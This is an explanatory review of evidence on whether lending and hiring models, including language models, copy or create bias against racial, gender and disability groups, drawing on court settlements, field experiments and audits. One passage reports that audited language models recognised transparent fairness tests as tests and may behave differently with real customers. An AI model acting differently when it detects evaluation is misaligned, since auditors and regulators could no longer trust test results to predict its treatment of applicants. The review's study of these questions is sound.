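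Earnest used models to score applicants and recommend whether to lend and at what rate. Its written policy required a senior credit officer or a committee to approve any exception, but the state alleged that individual underwriters could override the model's recommendations on both approval and price until 2018. They had no written policy on how to make exceptions and no standard way to record them. A five-page appendix listed factors to consider but did not explain how to weigh them. An underwriter could, for example, offer better terms to someone with a job at a top law firm, even if the score called for a higher rate. Some applicants with similar finances got different results, and employees discussed individual underwriters' biases in internal messages.

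In 2019 Earnest, which already refinanced student loans, began offering new ones. The state alleged that Earnest designed the model for the new loans "in part or in whole, to replicate" its earlier refinancing decisions, which the state called arbitrary and unfair. If so, the model was a clone of past decisions in the broad sense, although the document doesn't explain how Earnest built it.

The document also doesn't measure how much bias the later model copied. It gives no approval rates by race for the underwriters or the model, and it doesn't show that the underwriters' exceptions favored one racial group. Inconsistent decisions create a treatment gap only if they go against one group more often than another.

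Until September 2017, the refinancing model raised or lowered an applicant's score according to how often former students of the same college defaulted. The state also alleged that this penalized Black and Hispanic applicants more often than white ones. This bias came from a variable that people had chosen because they expected it to predict default, not from imitating underwriters. The later model could still have inherited the bias, because some of the refinancing decisions it allegedly replicated depended on college default rates.

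The state also accused Earnest of never testing its models for unequal results. Earnest denied all the allegations and settled without admitting any of them. The settlement requires it to test its models and automatic rejection rules every year, and to define events, such as the launch of a new model, that require additional tests. It must also check its underwriters' decisions every year. For each application, it must record the inputs, the model's prediction, how it used that prediction, the decision, the price and any later defaults. An analyst could use records like these to compare the model with the underwriters, which the published evidence doesn't allow.

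### How loan officers use discretion

*Measuring Bias in Consumer Lending* (Dobbie, Liberman and colleagues, 2021) studied a British company that makes small loans at an average interest rate of about 600% a year. Its examiners could approve or refuse any first-time applicant above a minimum credit score, but could not change the loan terms. Branches assigned applicants to examiners by rotation, so chance largely determined whether an applicant got a lenient or a strict examiner. The data cover 45,507 applications and 254 examiners.

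The rotation let the researchers estimate profits from marginal applicants, those who would get a loan from a lenient examiner but not from a strict one. If examiners hold every group to the same standard, marginal applicants from each group should be equally profitable. But marginal immigrants brought in £570 more over the long run than marginal native-born applicants, and marginal older applicants brought in £347 more than marginal younger ones. Examiners were therefore holding immigrants and older people to a stricter standard. Marginal men and women were about equally profitable.

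The evidence suggests that the bias came from how the examiners were paid rather than from prejudice. Their bonuses rose with the number of loans they made and fell with the number that defaulted in the first few months. Immigrants and older people were more likely to default early than other applicants with the same expected long-run profit. Much of that profit came from customers who borrowed again, which did not increase an examiner's bonus. When Dobbie and colleagues repeated the test using early default instead of long-run profit, the bias disappeared.

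A model trained on these examiners' decisions would probably learn the higher bar. A model trained on early default, which is an outcome rather than a decision, might learn it too, because the examiners' decisions closely resembled those of a rule designed to minimize early default. Dobbie and colleagues estimate that deciding marginal applications with a model trained to predict long-run profit would have eliminated the bias and raised profit per applicant by about 61%. This estimate comes from a simulation on past data, however, and at such interest rates, a loan that is profitable for the lender may not be good for the borrower.

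Dobbie and colleagues cite US experiments, conducted in person and by correspondence, in which mortgage loan officers treated fictitious Black and Hispanic customers worse than otherwise identical white ones. These experiments tested how officers respond to inquiries, so they may capture unequal treatment that never appears in a log of applications.

*Racial Disparities in the U.S. Mortgage Market*, which uses records of actual mortgages, also finds that minority borrowers had less access to credit than otherwise identical white borrowers, even when both used the same bank and loan officer. The gap therefore can't be entirely due to minority borrowers using stricter banks or meeting stricter officers. Differences in borrowing costs were close to zero.

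### Why a raw approval gap is not a treatment gap

Much of the US evidence comes from data collected under the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act (HMDA), which requires lenders to report their mortgage applications and decisions, along with applicants' race and ethnicity. *Hidden in the Reasons* (Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) reports that, for a common type of home purchase loan in 2023, lenders refused 16.6% of Black applicants, 12.0% of Hispanic white applicants, 9.0% of Asian applicants and 5.8% of non-Hispanic white applicants. The difference of 10.8 percentage points between Black and non-Hispanic white applicants is a treatment gap only to the extent that their cases were comparable.

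The public data can't settle that question, because they leave out much of what lenders consider. *Counterfactual Fairness in Mortgage Lending via Matching and Randomization* (2021) points out that they contain neither credit scores nor payment records. Agarwal and colleagues add that savings, length of employment and details of other debts are missing. If weak credit histories are more common in one group, an analyst who cannot see them may mistake their effect for discrimination.

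*How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending* (Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo, 2024) used confidential HMDA data, which contain more information about applicants' credit risk. Minority applicants had significantly lower credit scores and more debt relative to their resources, and automated systems that did not consider race approved them less often. The risk factors in the data explained most of the difference in refusal rates, leaving a gap of 1 to 2 percentage points. At least part of the remaining gap reflected risks that the researchers could not observe directly.

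These findings suggest that the treatment gap in recent mortgage decisions is much smaller than the raw gap, but it could still affect many people. *Counterfactual Fairness in Mortgage Lending via Matching and Randomization* counts 362,652 applications from African Americans in its 2019 data, so a treatment gap of one percentage point would mean about 3,600 more refusals in a year.

Comparisons that adjust for risk factors also miss some unfairness. A lender that treats similar applications alike may still reject one group more often because employers or home appraisers discriminated against people in that group.

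A model trained on the public data has the same problem as the analyst. Like the refund agent that never saw customers' photographs, it can learn to treat similar people differently even if the lenders did not.

### Models trained on past approvals

Researchers rarely know how biased the decisions in a log were, so they can't easily tell how much of that bias a model has copied. *De-Biasing Models of Biased Decisions* (Tenev, 2024) addresses this by adding a known amount of bias to real decisions on 2,067,993 mortgage applications from 2018. Tenev worked at the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, a US bank regulator, and his data included credit scores.

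Tenev randomly changed approvals of Hispanic or Latino applicants into refusals until the group's refusal rate had doubled. He then trained a model to predict the altered decisions from standard information such as credit score, debt, income, property type and county, but not ethnicity. The model was XGBoost, a common method that combines many small decision trees. He chose a cut-off at which it would refuse about the same share of all applicants as in the altered data. The refusal rates were as follows, with the model's measured on applications that he had kept out of training:

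| | Hispanic or Latino | Other applicants | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original decisions | 9.5% | 6.2% | 3.3 points |
| Decisions with added bias | 19.3% | 6.2% | 13.1 points |
| Model trained without ethnicity | 17.3% | 6.4% | 10.9 points |

Leaving out ethnicity reduced the difference in refusal rates by only 2.2 points. These figures are not adjusted for any real differences in applicants' finances, but the added refusals were unrelated to finances.

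The model reproduced the higher refusal rate but did not refuse the same people. Tenev had chosen the additional refusals at random, so nothing in those applicants' files set them apart from other Hispanic applicants. Among Hispanic applicants, the model predicted the lenders' original decisions better (AUC 0.765) than the altered decisions it had learned from (AUC 0.626). It seems to have turned a random penalty into a systematic one that fell mostly on Hispanic applicants with weaker files.

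In a second experiment, Tenev changed approvals into refusals in the neighborhoods with the highest proportions of Hispanic residents. This imitates redlining, in which lenders avoid certain areas because of who lives there. The only location data the model received was each property's county, which is much larger than a neighborhood, but it still refused many of the affected applicants. Both experiments show that a model can copy bias through ordinary mortgage data. Because Tenev added the bias himself, they don't measure how much bias real lenders' decisions contain.

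Recent studies have trained models on real mortgage decisions, but they address different questions. Cheng and colleagues, for example, counted agreement with lenders as success. *A Rank Graduation metric for Algorithmic fairness* (2026) compares four models that predict refusals, using 446,902 applications from New York State in 2017. A random forest had the smallest difference in prediction errors between two protected groups, but the paper cautions that this is not evidence of fairness. An error here is a disagreement with the lender, so a model that copied biased decisions perfectly would have no errors for either group.

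*Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) compares several kinds of model trained on 2021 HMDA data and finds that the disparities between white and Black applicants depend partly on the kind of model. Two lenders with identical records could therefore end up with models that treat applicants differently.

*The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) discusses an earlier study of 2019 mortgage decisions and concludes that a model trained on past approvals captures both the lenders' criteria and their racial bias. Tenev's experiments support the general point, but data without credit scores can't separate the criteria from the bias. None of these studies compares a real lender's treatment gap with that of a model trained on the lender's decisions.

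### Automation that did not learn from staff

Automation can also narrow racial gaps, as it did in the Paycheck Protection Program. Starting in 2020, private lenders in the program made pandemic loans to small US businesses. The government guaranteed the loans in full and set their size as a percentage of payroll, so lenders did not need to assess credit risk. But many lenders received far more applications than they could process and had to decide whom to serve first.

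*Lender Automation and Racial Disparities in Credit Access* (Howell, Kuchler and colleagues, 2024) studied small banks that began using an outside company's software to process Paycheck Protection Program loans. Before the change, 4.4% of the banks' loans under the program went to Black-owned businesses. Automation raised that share by 6 percentage points relative to comparable banks that did not automate. The effect was still 4.3 points after the researchers accounted for loan size, location and other characteristics of the businesses. Automation made small loans cheaper to process and helped banks reach businesses in more places, but this explained only part of the increase.

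The researchers also had data from Lendio, an online marketplace that sent about 280,000 completed applications to different lenders roughly at random. At conventional lenders, Black-owned businesses were 3.9 percentage points less likely than other businesses to get a loan. There was no gap at fintech lenders, which process applications online with much more automation. A Black-owned business whose application went to a conventional lender was 5.8 percentage points more likely to get no loan from the program at all.

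The automation in this study followed set procedures for tasks such as checking income and payroll. It did not learn from past approvals or repayment, so it had no biased decisions to copy. The study is good evidence for reducing staff discretion in routine processing, but weak evidence about what happens when an agent learns from the staff it replaces.

In ordinary mortgage lending, *Racial Disparities in the U.S. Mortgage Market* associates automated underwriting with smaller racial gaps in access to credit and slightly larger gaps in its cost. The main US systems combine eligibility rules with estimates of default risk, so they too are not trained to imitate loan officers. The association may be partly due to other differences between lenders or loans with automated underwriting and those without it.

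A system that predicts repayment can still favor some groups. Coots, Bartlett and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithmic Bias in Lending*, audited a US online platform that uses a model of default risk to approve and price personal loans with no human involvement. They calculated the annual return on 79,251 loans made in 2019. Loans to Black borrowers returned 7.7%, compared with 8.3% to 8.8% for white, Hispanic and Asian borrowers. Loans to men returned 8.3%, and loans to women 9.1%.

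These differences suggest that the platform charged Black borrowers and men too little for their risk, and women too much. The platform aimed for higher returns from riskier borrowers. Its return targets for Black borrowers and men were among the highest, so their loans should have been slightly more profitable than others. Coots and colleagues trace the problem to risk estimates that were too low for Black borrowers and too high for women. They tested this by training a model on the same inputs, because the platform withheld its own risk scores.

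The audit contains no evidence that biased staff had selected the earlier borrowers, so it does not establish that the lower prices for Black borrowers are an example of the reversal that Rambachan and Roth describe. A simpler explanation is that the model does not use race or gender. If men and women with identical files repay at different rates, for example, such a model gives them the same estimate, which is too low for one group and too high for the other. Coots and colleagues show that adding race and gender would correct the errors, but fair lending law prohibits lenders from doing so.

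### Language models as loan officers

A lender that builds an agent from a general-purpose language model may start with a bias that did not come from its own staff. In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs* (2025), Bowen, Stein and colleagues tested for such bias with 1,000 real mortgage applications from HMDA data. They described each applicant once as Black and once as white, at each of three credit scores, and asked the model whether to approve the loan and at what interest rate.

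The paper's main model, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, recommended approval 8.5 percentage points less often for Black applicants and gave them interest rates 0.35 percentage points higher. At the lowest credit score, the approval gap was 13.3 percentage points. Eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta showed similar patterns. The paper equates the approval gap with a 52-point difference in credit score, but the researchers' later conference slides put it at 120 points, so the size of the effect in those terms is less clear.

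Whoever decides on a real application seldom sees race stated so directly, and the effect was much smaller when the clues were subtler. In those slides, Bowen, Price and colleagues (2026) report an approval gap of 1.3 points when only the applicant's name suggested race. When they instead varied the city, using those with the highest and lowest proportions of Black residents in each state, approvals did not differ significantly. The model still recommended slightly higher interest rates in the cities with more Black residents.

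The researchers also compared the model with real lenders, using 1,000 approved loans for which they had actual credit scores. After adjusting for credit score, debt and loan size relative to property value, they found that lenders charged Black and white borrowers about the same rates. The model also recommended about the same rates for both groups when it was not given the borrower's race, but when it was, it recommended rates 0.43 percentage points higher for Black borrowers. The model had not been trained on these lenders' decisions, which in any case showed no similar gap for it to copy.

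Other tests of language models have had mixed results. Cook and Kazinnik (2025), in *Social Group Bias in AI Finance*, gave open models simulated applicants who differed only in race, and report larger gaps than those in historical lending data. Their simplest test gave a model only a man's race and credit score. At low scores, the model suggested higher interest rates for Black applicants but was also more confident that they should get the loan.

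Agarwal and colleagues left race out of the loan applications and varied the neighborhood. They took 8,373 applications that lenders had refused, all from areas with large minority populations, and paired each with a copy that kept the applicant's finances the same but changed the location to a mostly white area with similar incomes in the same metropolitan region. Three of the four small open models refused the original more often than the copy. The average gap ranged from 0.6 to 12.0 percentage points depending on the model, and the largest gap for any group in any state was 20.6 points.

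The reasons the models gave for refusing an application also changed with the neighborhood. One model, adapted for finance, cited credit history more often for minority areas, although the prompt contained no information about it. Most of the reasons that models added for minority areas were not ones the actual lender had given, which is further evidence that these models were not reproducing lenders' decisions.

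Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that the missing financial information may have made the models rely more on neighborhood, and so exaggerated the gaps. They also used a different prompt format from the one used in the models' training, which may help explain why their instructions against bias had inconsistent effects. Telling one model to ignore neighborhood demographics cut its average gap from 12.0 to 5.6 points, while asking it to act as a fair lending examiner raised the gap to 14.1. Bowen and colleagues had eliminated GPT-4 Turbo's approval gap by telling it to "use no bias".

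Even the direction of the bias is uncertain. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) sent five models 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage, changing only the applicant's name. The models favored minority applicants in all three fields when they rated applications one at a time. They nearly always recognized the more transparent tests as tests, so they may behave differently with real customers. A lender therefore can't rely on published results to predict which applicants its agent will favor, even before training it on its staff's decisions.

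## What does the evidence from hiring show?

An employer can train a hiring model on records of whom its recruiters invited to interview, whom its interviewers offered a job, or who works there now. All of these depend on decisions by staff. Even a job offer, which looks like an outcome to the recruiter who read the résumé, is an interviewer's judgment. The hiring systems with the best public evidence learned from different records, which helps explain why some shut out groups that recruiters had overlooked while others gave those groups more chances.

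### Amazon's recruiting tool

The most famous example, an Amazon recruiting tool, is poorly documented. Dastin (2018), in *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women*, reported for Reuters that an Amazon team had been building programs since 2014 to rate job applicants from one to five stars. By 2015 the company had realized that the ratings for technical jobs were not gender-neutral. The models had learned from résumés Amazon had received over ten years, most of them from men. They gave lower ratings to résumés that contained the word "women's", as in a women's chess club, and to graduates of two all-women's colleges. They also favored verbs more common on male engineers' résumés, such as "executed" and "captured".

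Reuters got nearly all of these details from five people it did not name, and the one about verbs from a single person. The sources also said Amazon edited the programs to treat the known terms neutrally, but that this did not rule out other kinds of discrimination. They said the tool often recommended unqualified people too, and that executives lost hope in the project. Amazon declined to comment on the tool's problems. It said its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates, but did not dispute that they had looked at its recommendations.

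Dastin does not report what Amazon trained the models to predict, so the source of the bias is unclear. Training a model on résumés from men does not by itself teach it to prefer men. If the models learned to predict which applicants Amazon had hired, and recruiters had hired men at a higher rate than comparable women, then the tool was copying the recruiters' preference. If the models scored people by how closely they resembled past applicants or employees, they could have penalized women because there were few women in the data, even if recruiters had been fair. The story is reasonable evidence that a model can pick up gender from the wording of a résumé, but it can't establish that Amazon's recruiters were biased or that the tool learned the bias from them.

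### A model that tries unfamiliar applicants

*Hiring as Exploration* (Li, Raymond and Bergman, 2025) draws on much better records. It covers 88,666 applications to a Fortune 500 company between January 2016 and April 2019, for jobs in consulting, financial analysis and data science. At the first stage, the company's recruiters read what people submitted online, without meeting the applicants, and reject 95% of them. About one in ten of those interviewed is hired.

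Li and colleagues trained a model on applications from 2016 and 2017, then had it choose whom to interview from the 39,947 applications that arrived later. Each month, it could select as many applicants as the recruiters had. The model learned to predict whether the company would hire an applicant after an interview, so its training data included the 2,617 people whom recruiters had interviewed in the first two years, but not the tens of thousands they had turned away. The researchers did not train it to predict whom recruiters would interview, although they describe that approach as common, because it confuses a decision with the quality of the decision.

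A second model started from the same predictions but added a bonus for applicants it knew little about. Its score for an applicant with recorded facts x is

$$\text{score}(x) = \hat{E}[Y \mid x] + \alpha B(x), \qquad B(x) = \sqrt{(x-\bar{x})^{\top} V^{-1} (x-\bar{x})}$$

Here Y is 1 if the company would hire the applicant after an interview and 0 if not, so the first term is the predicted chance of a hire. The bonus B is large when the applicant's education, work history or demographics are far from the average x̄, especially on features that varied little among earlier applicants. V measures that variation. The constant α, set at 1.96, determines the bonus's weight. Suppose one applicant has a 12% predicted chance and a weighted bonus of 2 points, and another has a 10% chance and a bonus of 8. The ordinary model ranks the first applicant higher, and the exploring model ranks the second higher,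 18 to 14. Interviewing the second applicant gives the model information about similar people, so their bonus shrinks. Whether the model keeps choosing them then depends on how often the company hires them.

Black and Hispanic people made up 13% of applicants. The two models treated them very differently:

| | Recruiters | Ordinary model | Exploring model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black and Hispanic share of interviews | 9.4% | 4.2% | 24.3% |
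| Women's share of interviews | 34% | 41% | 38% |
| Estimated share of interviewees hired | 10% | 32% | 27% |

The last row is an estimate because the company never interviewed many of the people the models chose. Li and colleagues estimated how these people would have done by looking at interviewed applicants with similar files. They also ran a check that relies less on the assumption that applicants with similar files would do equally well. As in the British loan study, chance decided who got a lenient recruiter. Among borderline applicants, whom only a lenient recruiter would interview, the company hired 8.5% of those whom the exploring model scored above the median and 6.3% of those below. This difference is in the same direction as the one in the table but much smaller, as one might expect when comparing two halves of a borderline group instead of the models' top choices.

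The ordinary model learned to select a low share of Black and Hispanic applicants from what happened after recruiters chose whom to interview. The recruiters' own share was more than twice as high. These applicants received 9.4% of interviews in 2018 and 2019 but were fewer than 5% of all hires over the whole period, so something after the résumé stage seems to have reduced their share. They were probably not just turning down offers, because when the researchers trained the model to predict offers instead of hires, the Black and Hispanic share of its selections fell below 2%. We can't tell from the records whether interviewers were biased or judged these applicants accurately, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that managers' discretion may distort both the hire and offer labels.

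The reversal that Rambachan and Roth describe probably did little to help these applicants, because it depends on staff having useful information that the model lacks. Recruiters at this company saw little beyond the recorded facts, and applicants picked by strict recruiters were no more likely to get a job than those picked by lenient ones.

Li and colleagues trained a separate model to predict whom recruiters would interview, but only as a stand-in for the recruiters' judgment. It ranked an interviewed applicant above a rejected one 77% of the time. Its scores were almost useless for predicting who would get a job, so its close agreement with recruiters would have been a poor reason to adopt it. Among interviewed applicants, the company had hired 7.5% of those whom only the recruiter model ranked in the top half, compared with 16.7% of those whom only the ordinary model ranked there.

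The researchers tried two other ways of handling demographics. Removing race, ethnicity and gender from the exploring model's inputs lowered the Black and Hispanic share of its interviews from 24% to 14%, still above the recruiters' level. Requiring the ordinary model to match the makeup of the applicant pool in every batch of 100 cut its estimated hire rate to about 10%. Strong minority applicants arrived at an uneven rate, so to meet the quota the model had to select too many minority applicants from some batches and too few from others.

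These results come from a simulation on past records, in which the models could learn only from applicants whom recruiters had also interviewed. The simulation gives little evidence about how an exploring model would change over several years, although the share of Black and Hispanic applicants among its choices did not decline during the 16 months of the test.

### A screener trained on inconsistent decisions

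Cowgill (2020), in *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms*, tested a model in a real hiring process. A large company had trained it on four years of applications for a software engineering job. An application counted as a success if it led to an offer and as a failure otherwise, even if recruiters had never interviewed the applicant. This is like a lender counting every refused applicant as someone who did not repay, so one might expect the model to copy the staff's bias.

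Over about a year, the model scored some 40,000 new applicants and flagged roughly 800 as having at least a 10% chance of an offer. Half of those flagged, chosen at random, automatically got an interview, and the other half went to recruiters as usual. Neither interviewers nor candidates knew about the experiment. Recruiters interviewed about half of the flagged applicants they handled, and the share interviewed was 30 percentage points higher in the automatic group. The extra interviews went to applicants whom the model had flagged but recruiters would have rejected.

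These people passed their interviews 37% of the time. Cowgill reports that they were 14% more likely to pass than candidates chosen by both the model and the recruiters, and 18% more likely to accept an offer. Once hired, they were 0.2 to 0.4 standard deviations more productive, measured by lines of code added and deleted. The model also increased the hiring of people recruiters tended to overlook, including women, racial minorities, graduates of less prestigious colleges, and people without referrals or work experience.

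Cowgill attributes this to noise, meaning inconsistency in the recruiters' decisions that is unrelated to the applicant. A recruiter might be in a better mood on a sunny day, or one recruiter might like a kind of résumé that a colleague would discard. As a result, some people from an overlooked group get an interview by luck, and the log records how they did.

His theory can be put as a choice between two candidates, one conventional and one unconventional. Suppose the unconventional candidate would pass an interview 60% of the time and the conventional one only 20%, but biased recruiters usually interview the conventional one. The table shows what three kinds of label would teach a model, with the unconventional candidate's figure first in each cell:

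| What the model learns to predict | Recruiters choose the unconventional candidate 10% of the time | Recruiters choose the unconventional candidate 30% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| An interview | 10% against 90% | 30% against 70% |
| An offer, counting people without an interview as failures | 6% against 18% | 18% against 14% |
| An offer, among people who had an interview | 60% against 20% | 60% against 20% |

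A clone of the recruiters' interview decisions, in the first row, prefers the conventional candidate either way. The second row is the label that Cowgill's company used. If q is the share of the time that recruiters choose the unconventional candidate, and p₁ and p₀ are the two candidates' chances of passing, the model prefers the unconventional candidate when

$$q\,p_1 > (1-q)\,p_0$$

With these numbers, the model always picks the better candidate if q exceeds 25%, but it still underrates the difference, since it learns a ratio of 18 to 14 when the true ratio is 60 to 20. If q is below 25%, the model always picks the conventional candidate, which makes it harsher than the recruiters, who occasionally chose the other one. The third row resembles the label that Li and colleagues used, which needs only enough interviews to estimate each group's results.

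*Bias and Productivity in Humans and Machines* (Cowgill, 2019) argues that when experts label the training data, careful and consistent experts may produce worse data than erratic ones. This applies only when the label contains some information about results. In this example, inconsistency would not help a pure clone unless recruiters were so inconsistent that they chose at random.

The evidence that the model succeeded is stronger than the evidence that noise in recruiters' decisions was the cause. Cowgill writes in the introduction to a 2020 draft that the strongest effects came from candidates whom recruiters had been unlikely to choose but had judged inconsistently. However, the sections meant to report this, on differences between candidates and on the role of noise, have headings but no text. The random draw supports the conclusion that the model found good candidates whom recruiters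 would have missed, but it does not by itself explain how the model found them.

### Why the two results differ

The table implies that the model Li and colleagues trained should have favored overlooked applicants more than Cowgill's did, because its label did not count recruiters' rejections as failures. The opposite happened for Black and Hispanic applicants. The simplest explanation is what happened at the interview stage. Cowgill's theory assumes that overlooked candidates do better once someone interviews them, and his experiment found some who did. At the company Li and colleagues studied, Black and Hispanic applicants seem to have done worse after reaching an interview. Leaving the recruiter's decision out of the label protects applicants from the recruiter's bias, but it does not protect them from the bias of interviewers or anyone else involved in hiring.

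Noise alone can't account for the difference. The recruiters in *Hiring as Exploration* were inconsistent too, and one at the 75th percentile of leniency passed 50% more applicants than one at the 25th. But strict and lenient recruiters seem to have ranked people in much the same order. A lenient recruiter therefore passed more applicants whom a strict one would have narrowly rejected, but still gave little chance to people whom both ranked low. The exploring model deliberately gave such people a chance, which Cowgill's recruiters may have done by accident.

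The studies' designs also matter. Cowgill's model could only add interviews, not take them away, and the company had no fixed number of jobs to fill. The ordinary model that Li and colleagues tested chose every applicant who got an interview, so giving an interview to one applicant meant denying it to another. If Cowgill's company had let its model reject people, some of the groups that gained might have lost. The results also conflict less than they first appear to, since women did better under the models in both studies.

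Cowgill notes that an algorithm may give inexperience a negative weight and still help inexperienced applicants, if the recruiters it replaces penalized inexperience even more. He reports that the weights in his experiment often pointed in the opposite direction from the real effects. The weights in Amazon's tool penalized the word "women's," but Dastin gives no figures showing whether women fared worse under the tool than under Amazon's recruiters.

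A recruiter who makes the final decision may still be influenced by the model. At the company Cowgill studied, when recruiters assessed flagged applicants without seeing the model's recommendation, they agreed with it on 60% of those who had not withdrawn. When recruiters knew that the model had recommended the applicant, they agreed 85% of the time.

### Pymetrics and shared vendors

Many employers buy their hiring models from outside companies. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) uses the records of one such company, pymetrics, from December 2018 to December 2022. The records cover 4,197,168 applications by 3,372,132 people for 1,746 positions at 156 employers, in industries from finance to warehousing. Earlier research had looked at single employers or sent out fictitious résumés, so it could not follow the same real applicants from one employer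 to the next.

Applicants to these positions play 12 or 16 short online games that measure traits such as willingness to take risks, processing speed and trust. For each client, pymetrics trains a model to distinguish at least 50 current employees in the role from random people in its database. The employer influences the model mainly by choosing those employees. The model scores each new applicant from 0 to 1 on how closely their play resembles that of the employees, and pymetrics recommends those who score at least 0.5. On average, 41.8% of applications were not recommended. Employers received about 2,400 applications per position, so they were unlikely to consider those applicants further.

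This training target differs from those in the two résumé studies. The positive examples are people the company once hired and has kept, rather than applicants a recruiter picked from a pool or people whose work somebody has measured. Past bias can therefore affect the model indirectly. If a company mostly hired people from one group, and groups differ on average in how they play the games, the model can learn to prefer that group's style of play without any information about race. Pymetrics knew of such risks and aimed to remove group differences from each model before using it.

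Taken together, the recommendations look acceptable under US guidance. The models recommended 58.3% of white applicants, 56.8% of Hispanic applicants, 53.3% of Asian applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants. The impact ratio for Black applicants was therefore 0.90, above the guidance's warning threshold of 0.8. Researchers at pymetrics had earlier pooled their own data in the same way and found no differences that would attract scrutiny.

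An employer fills one position at a time, and US guidance applies the test to each job, so Bommasani and colleagues calculated a separate ratio for every position with enough data. For Black applicants, there were 772 such positions. They counted a position as showing adverse impact if its ratio was below 0.8 and the difference was statistically significant. Of the 772 positions, 136 (17.6%) met both conditions. With hundreds of positions, some will fail the test by chance, so the researchers applied a correction that limits the expected share of false alarms among flagged positions to 5%. That left 10.6%, or about 82 positions.

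These positions received 25.9% of all applications from Black people, and 30.7% of Black applicants applied to at least one of them. For Asian applicants, 5.3% of positions showed adverse impact after the correction, and those positions received 14.7% of all applications from Asian people. If the models for every affected position had recommended Black and Asian applicants as often as the most favored group, about 41,000 more applications from these two groups would have gone forward.

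Pooling positions hides adverse impact because one position can offset another. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection*, a summary by the researchers, gives the example of a tool that often recommends Black applicants for warehouse jobs but seldom for finance jobs. Averaging the two can make it look as if the tool treats applicants equally. Even grouping positions by occupation concealed most of the adverse impact. In computing and mathematical jobs, the overall ratio for Black applicants was 0.81, yet 16.7% of the individual positions showed adverse impact after the correction.

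The study does not trace these gaps to past hiring. It does not compare each model's gap with the makeup of the employees the model learned from, or with the decisions the employer's own recruiters would have made. An impact ratio also does not show that comparable applicants got different results. Bommasani and colleagues did not test whether the games predict success at work. The Stanford HAI article's claim that such tools "increase racial bias" overstates the findings, because the data contain no human decisions to compare the tools with.

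About 60% of applicants did not report their race. Bommasani and colleagues expect this to make their count too low, since many positions had too few known Black or Asian applicants to test. The missing data could also distort the ratios in either direction if people who reported their race did better or worse than those who did not.

Among people who applied to four positions that used the same vendor, 10% were recommended for none of them. If the decisions had been unrelated and each position had rejected the average share of applicants, 41.8%, the figure would have been about 3%. Among people who applied to ten such positions, 4% were recommended for none, while unrelated decisions would have produced almost no such cases.

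Part of the reason is that pymetrics stored each person's game results and reused them for 330 days, so a bad result with one employer also counted with the next. Also, 42 models served more than one company, so a rejection by one of those companies guaranteed a rejection by another. Bommasani and colleagues looked for the same pattern in other researchers' experiment, which had sent about 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large US companies. Rejections there were about as scattered as chance would predict. The two data sets cover different jobs and countries and define success differently, but the contrast fits the idea that a shared vendor links employers' decisions.

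Repeated rejection is not in itself evidence of bias, because ten accurate assessments of a weak candidate would also agree. But when the researchers had pymetrics run a random sample of applicants through 495 of its models, each of the 939 people with results was recommended by at least 52 models, so none of them looked weak for every job. In a more realistic simulation, in which people applied only to positions connected to those they had really chosen, an applicant needed about 25 applications to bring the risk of being rejected everywhere below 0.1%, compared with ten if the decisions had been unrelated. An applicant who meets a biased recruiter at one firm can apply to another, which limits the harm, but the same bias in a shared model would be harder to escape, wherever it came from.

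*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) reports that in June 2026 a federal judge in California ruled that Workday must face class-action claims that its algorithms discriminated against Black applicants, women and older workers. Many large employers use Workday's screening software. The claims remain allegations, and the ruling did not decide whether the software discriminated or whether it learned to do so from employers' past choices.

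### What language models bring with them

As in lending, a general language model may favor some applicants before it is given any of the employer's records. Gao and colleagues tested 14 such models using 6,007 real US advertisements for entry-level jobs. They invented pairs of résumés that differed only in whether the candidate had a typically Black or typically white name. They asked each model to act as a hiring manager and answer yes or no to whether it would offer each candidate a phone interview, for about 24,000 pairs per model.

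The oldest model, OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo from 2023, responded positively to applicants with white-sounding names 2.12 percentage points more often than to those with Black-sounding names. An earlier experiment with real employers found a gap of 1.6 points in the same direction. Of the 13 newer models, nine favored Black-sounding names, by 0.37 to 3.01 points, and four showed no clear difference. GPT-3.5-turbo also favored men by 1.92 points, while ten of the 12 newer models with gender results favored women, by up to 5.8 points.

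Gao and colleagues interpret this as a change between generations of models. The evidence is strong that newer models rarely favor white or male candidates in this test, but the comparison includes only one older model. They suggest the change came from post-training, the stage in which developers train a model on selected examples of how it should respond, but their test can't confirm this.

Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026), in *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring*, compared models before and after post-training. They gave 29 models candidate profiles for 177 occupations, with qualifications on a numerical scale and race, gender and disability stated explicitly. Post-trained models selected women 13% more often than otherwise identical men, Black candidates 8% more often than white ones, and disabled candidates 6% less often than non-disabled ones. These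 are relative differences, not percentage points, so they are not directly comparable with the gaps in the other audit.

Post-training increased the advantage for women by 396%, the advantage for Black candidates by 413%, and the penalty for disability by 152% across ten pairs of models that differed only in that stage. The effects were small to begin with, so these percentages make the changes sound larger than they are. The models also barely responded to qualifications before post-training, which raised the weight on every qualification by 235% to 352%. Part of the increase may therefore have come from the models starting to respond to the profile at all. That can't explain why disability counts against a candidate while being Black or a woman counts in favor.

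Wang and colleagues looked for an explanation of the disability penalty in the post-training data of Olmo 3, a model whose developers have published everything they trained it on. In the safety data, examples supporting equal standing for disabled people were 34% less common than similar examples for gender and 40% less common than those for race. Post-training also shifted disability's contribution inside the model less favorably than that of race or gender. These findings suggest that the post-training data may contribute to the penalty, but the researchers did not retrain a model on more balanced data to see whether the penalty disappeared.

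Other tests give conflicting results on race. GeekWire's *AI overwhelmingly prefers white and male job candidates in new test* describes a University of Washington study in which three open models favored résumés with white-associated names 85% of the time and those with female-associated names only 11% of the time. Researchers report on VoxDev that leading models in a 2025 experiment favored women but disadvantaged Black men. Results also vary by country, as shown by the preference for Chinese and Caucasian men in the Singapore résumés.

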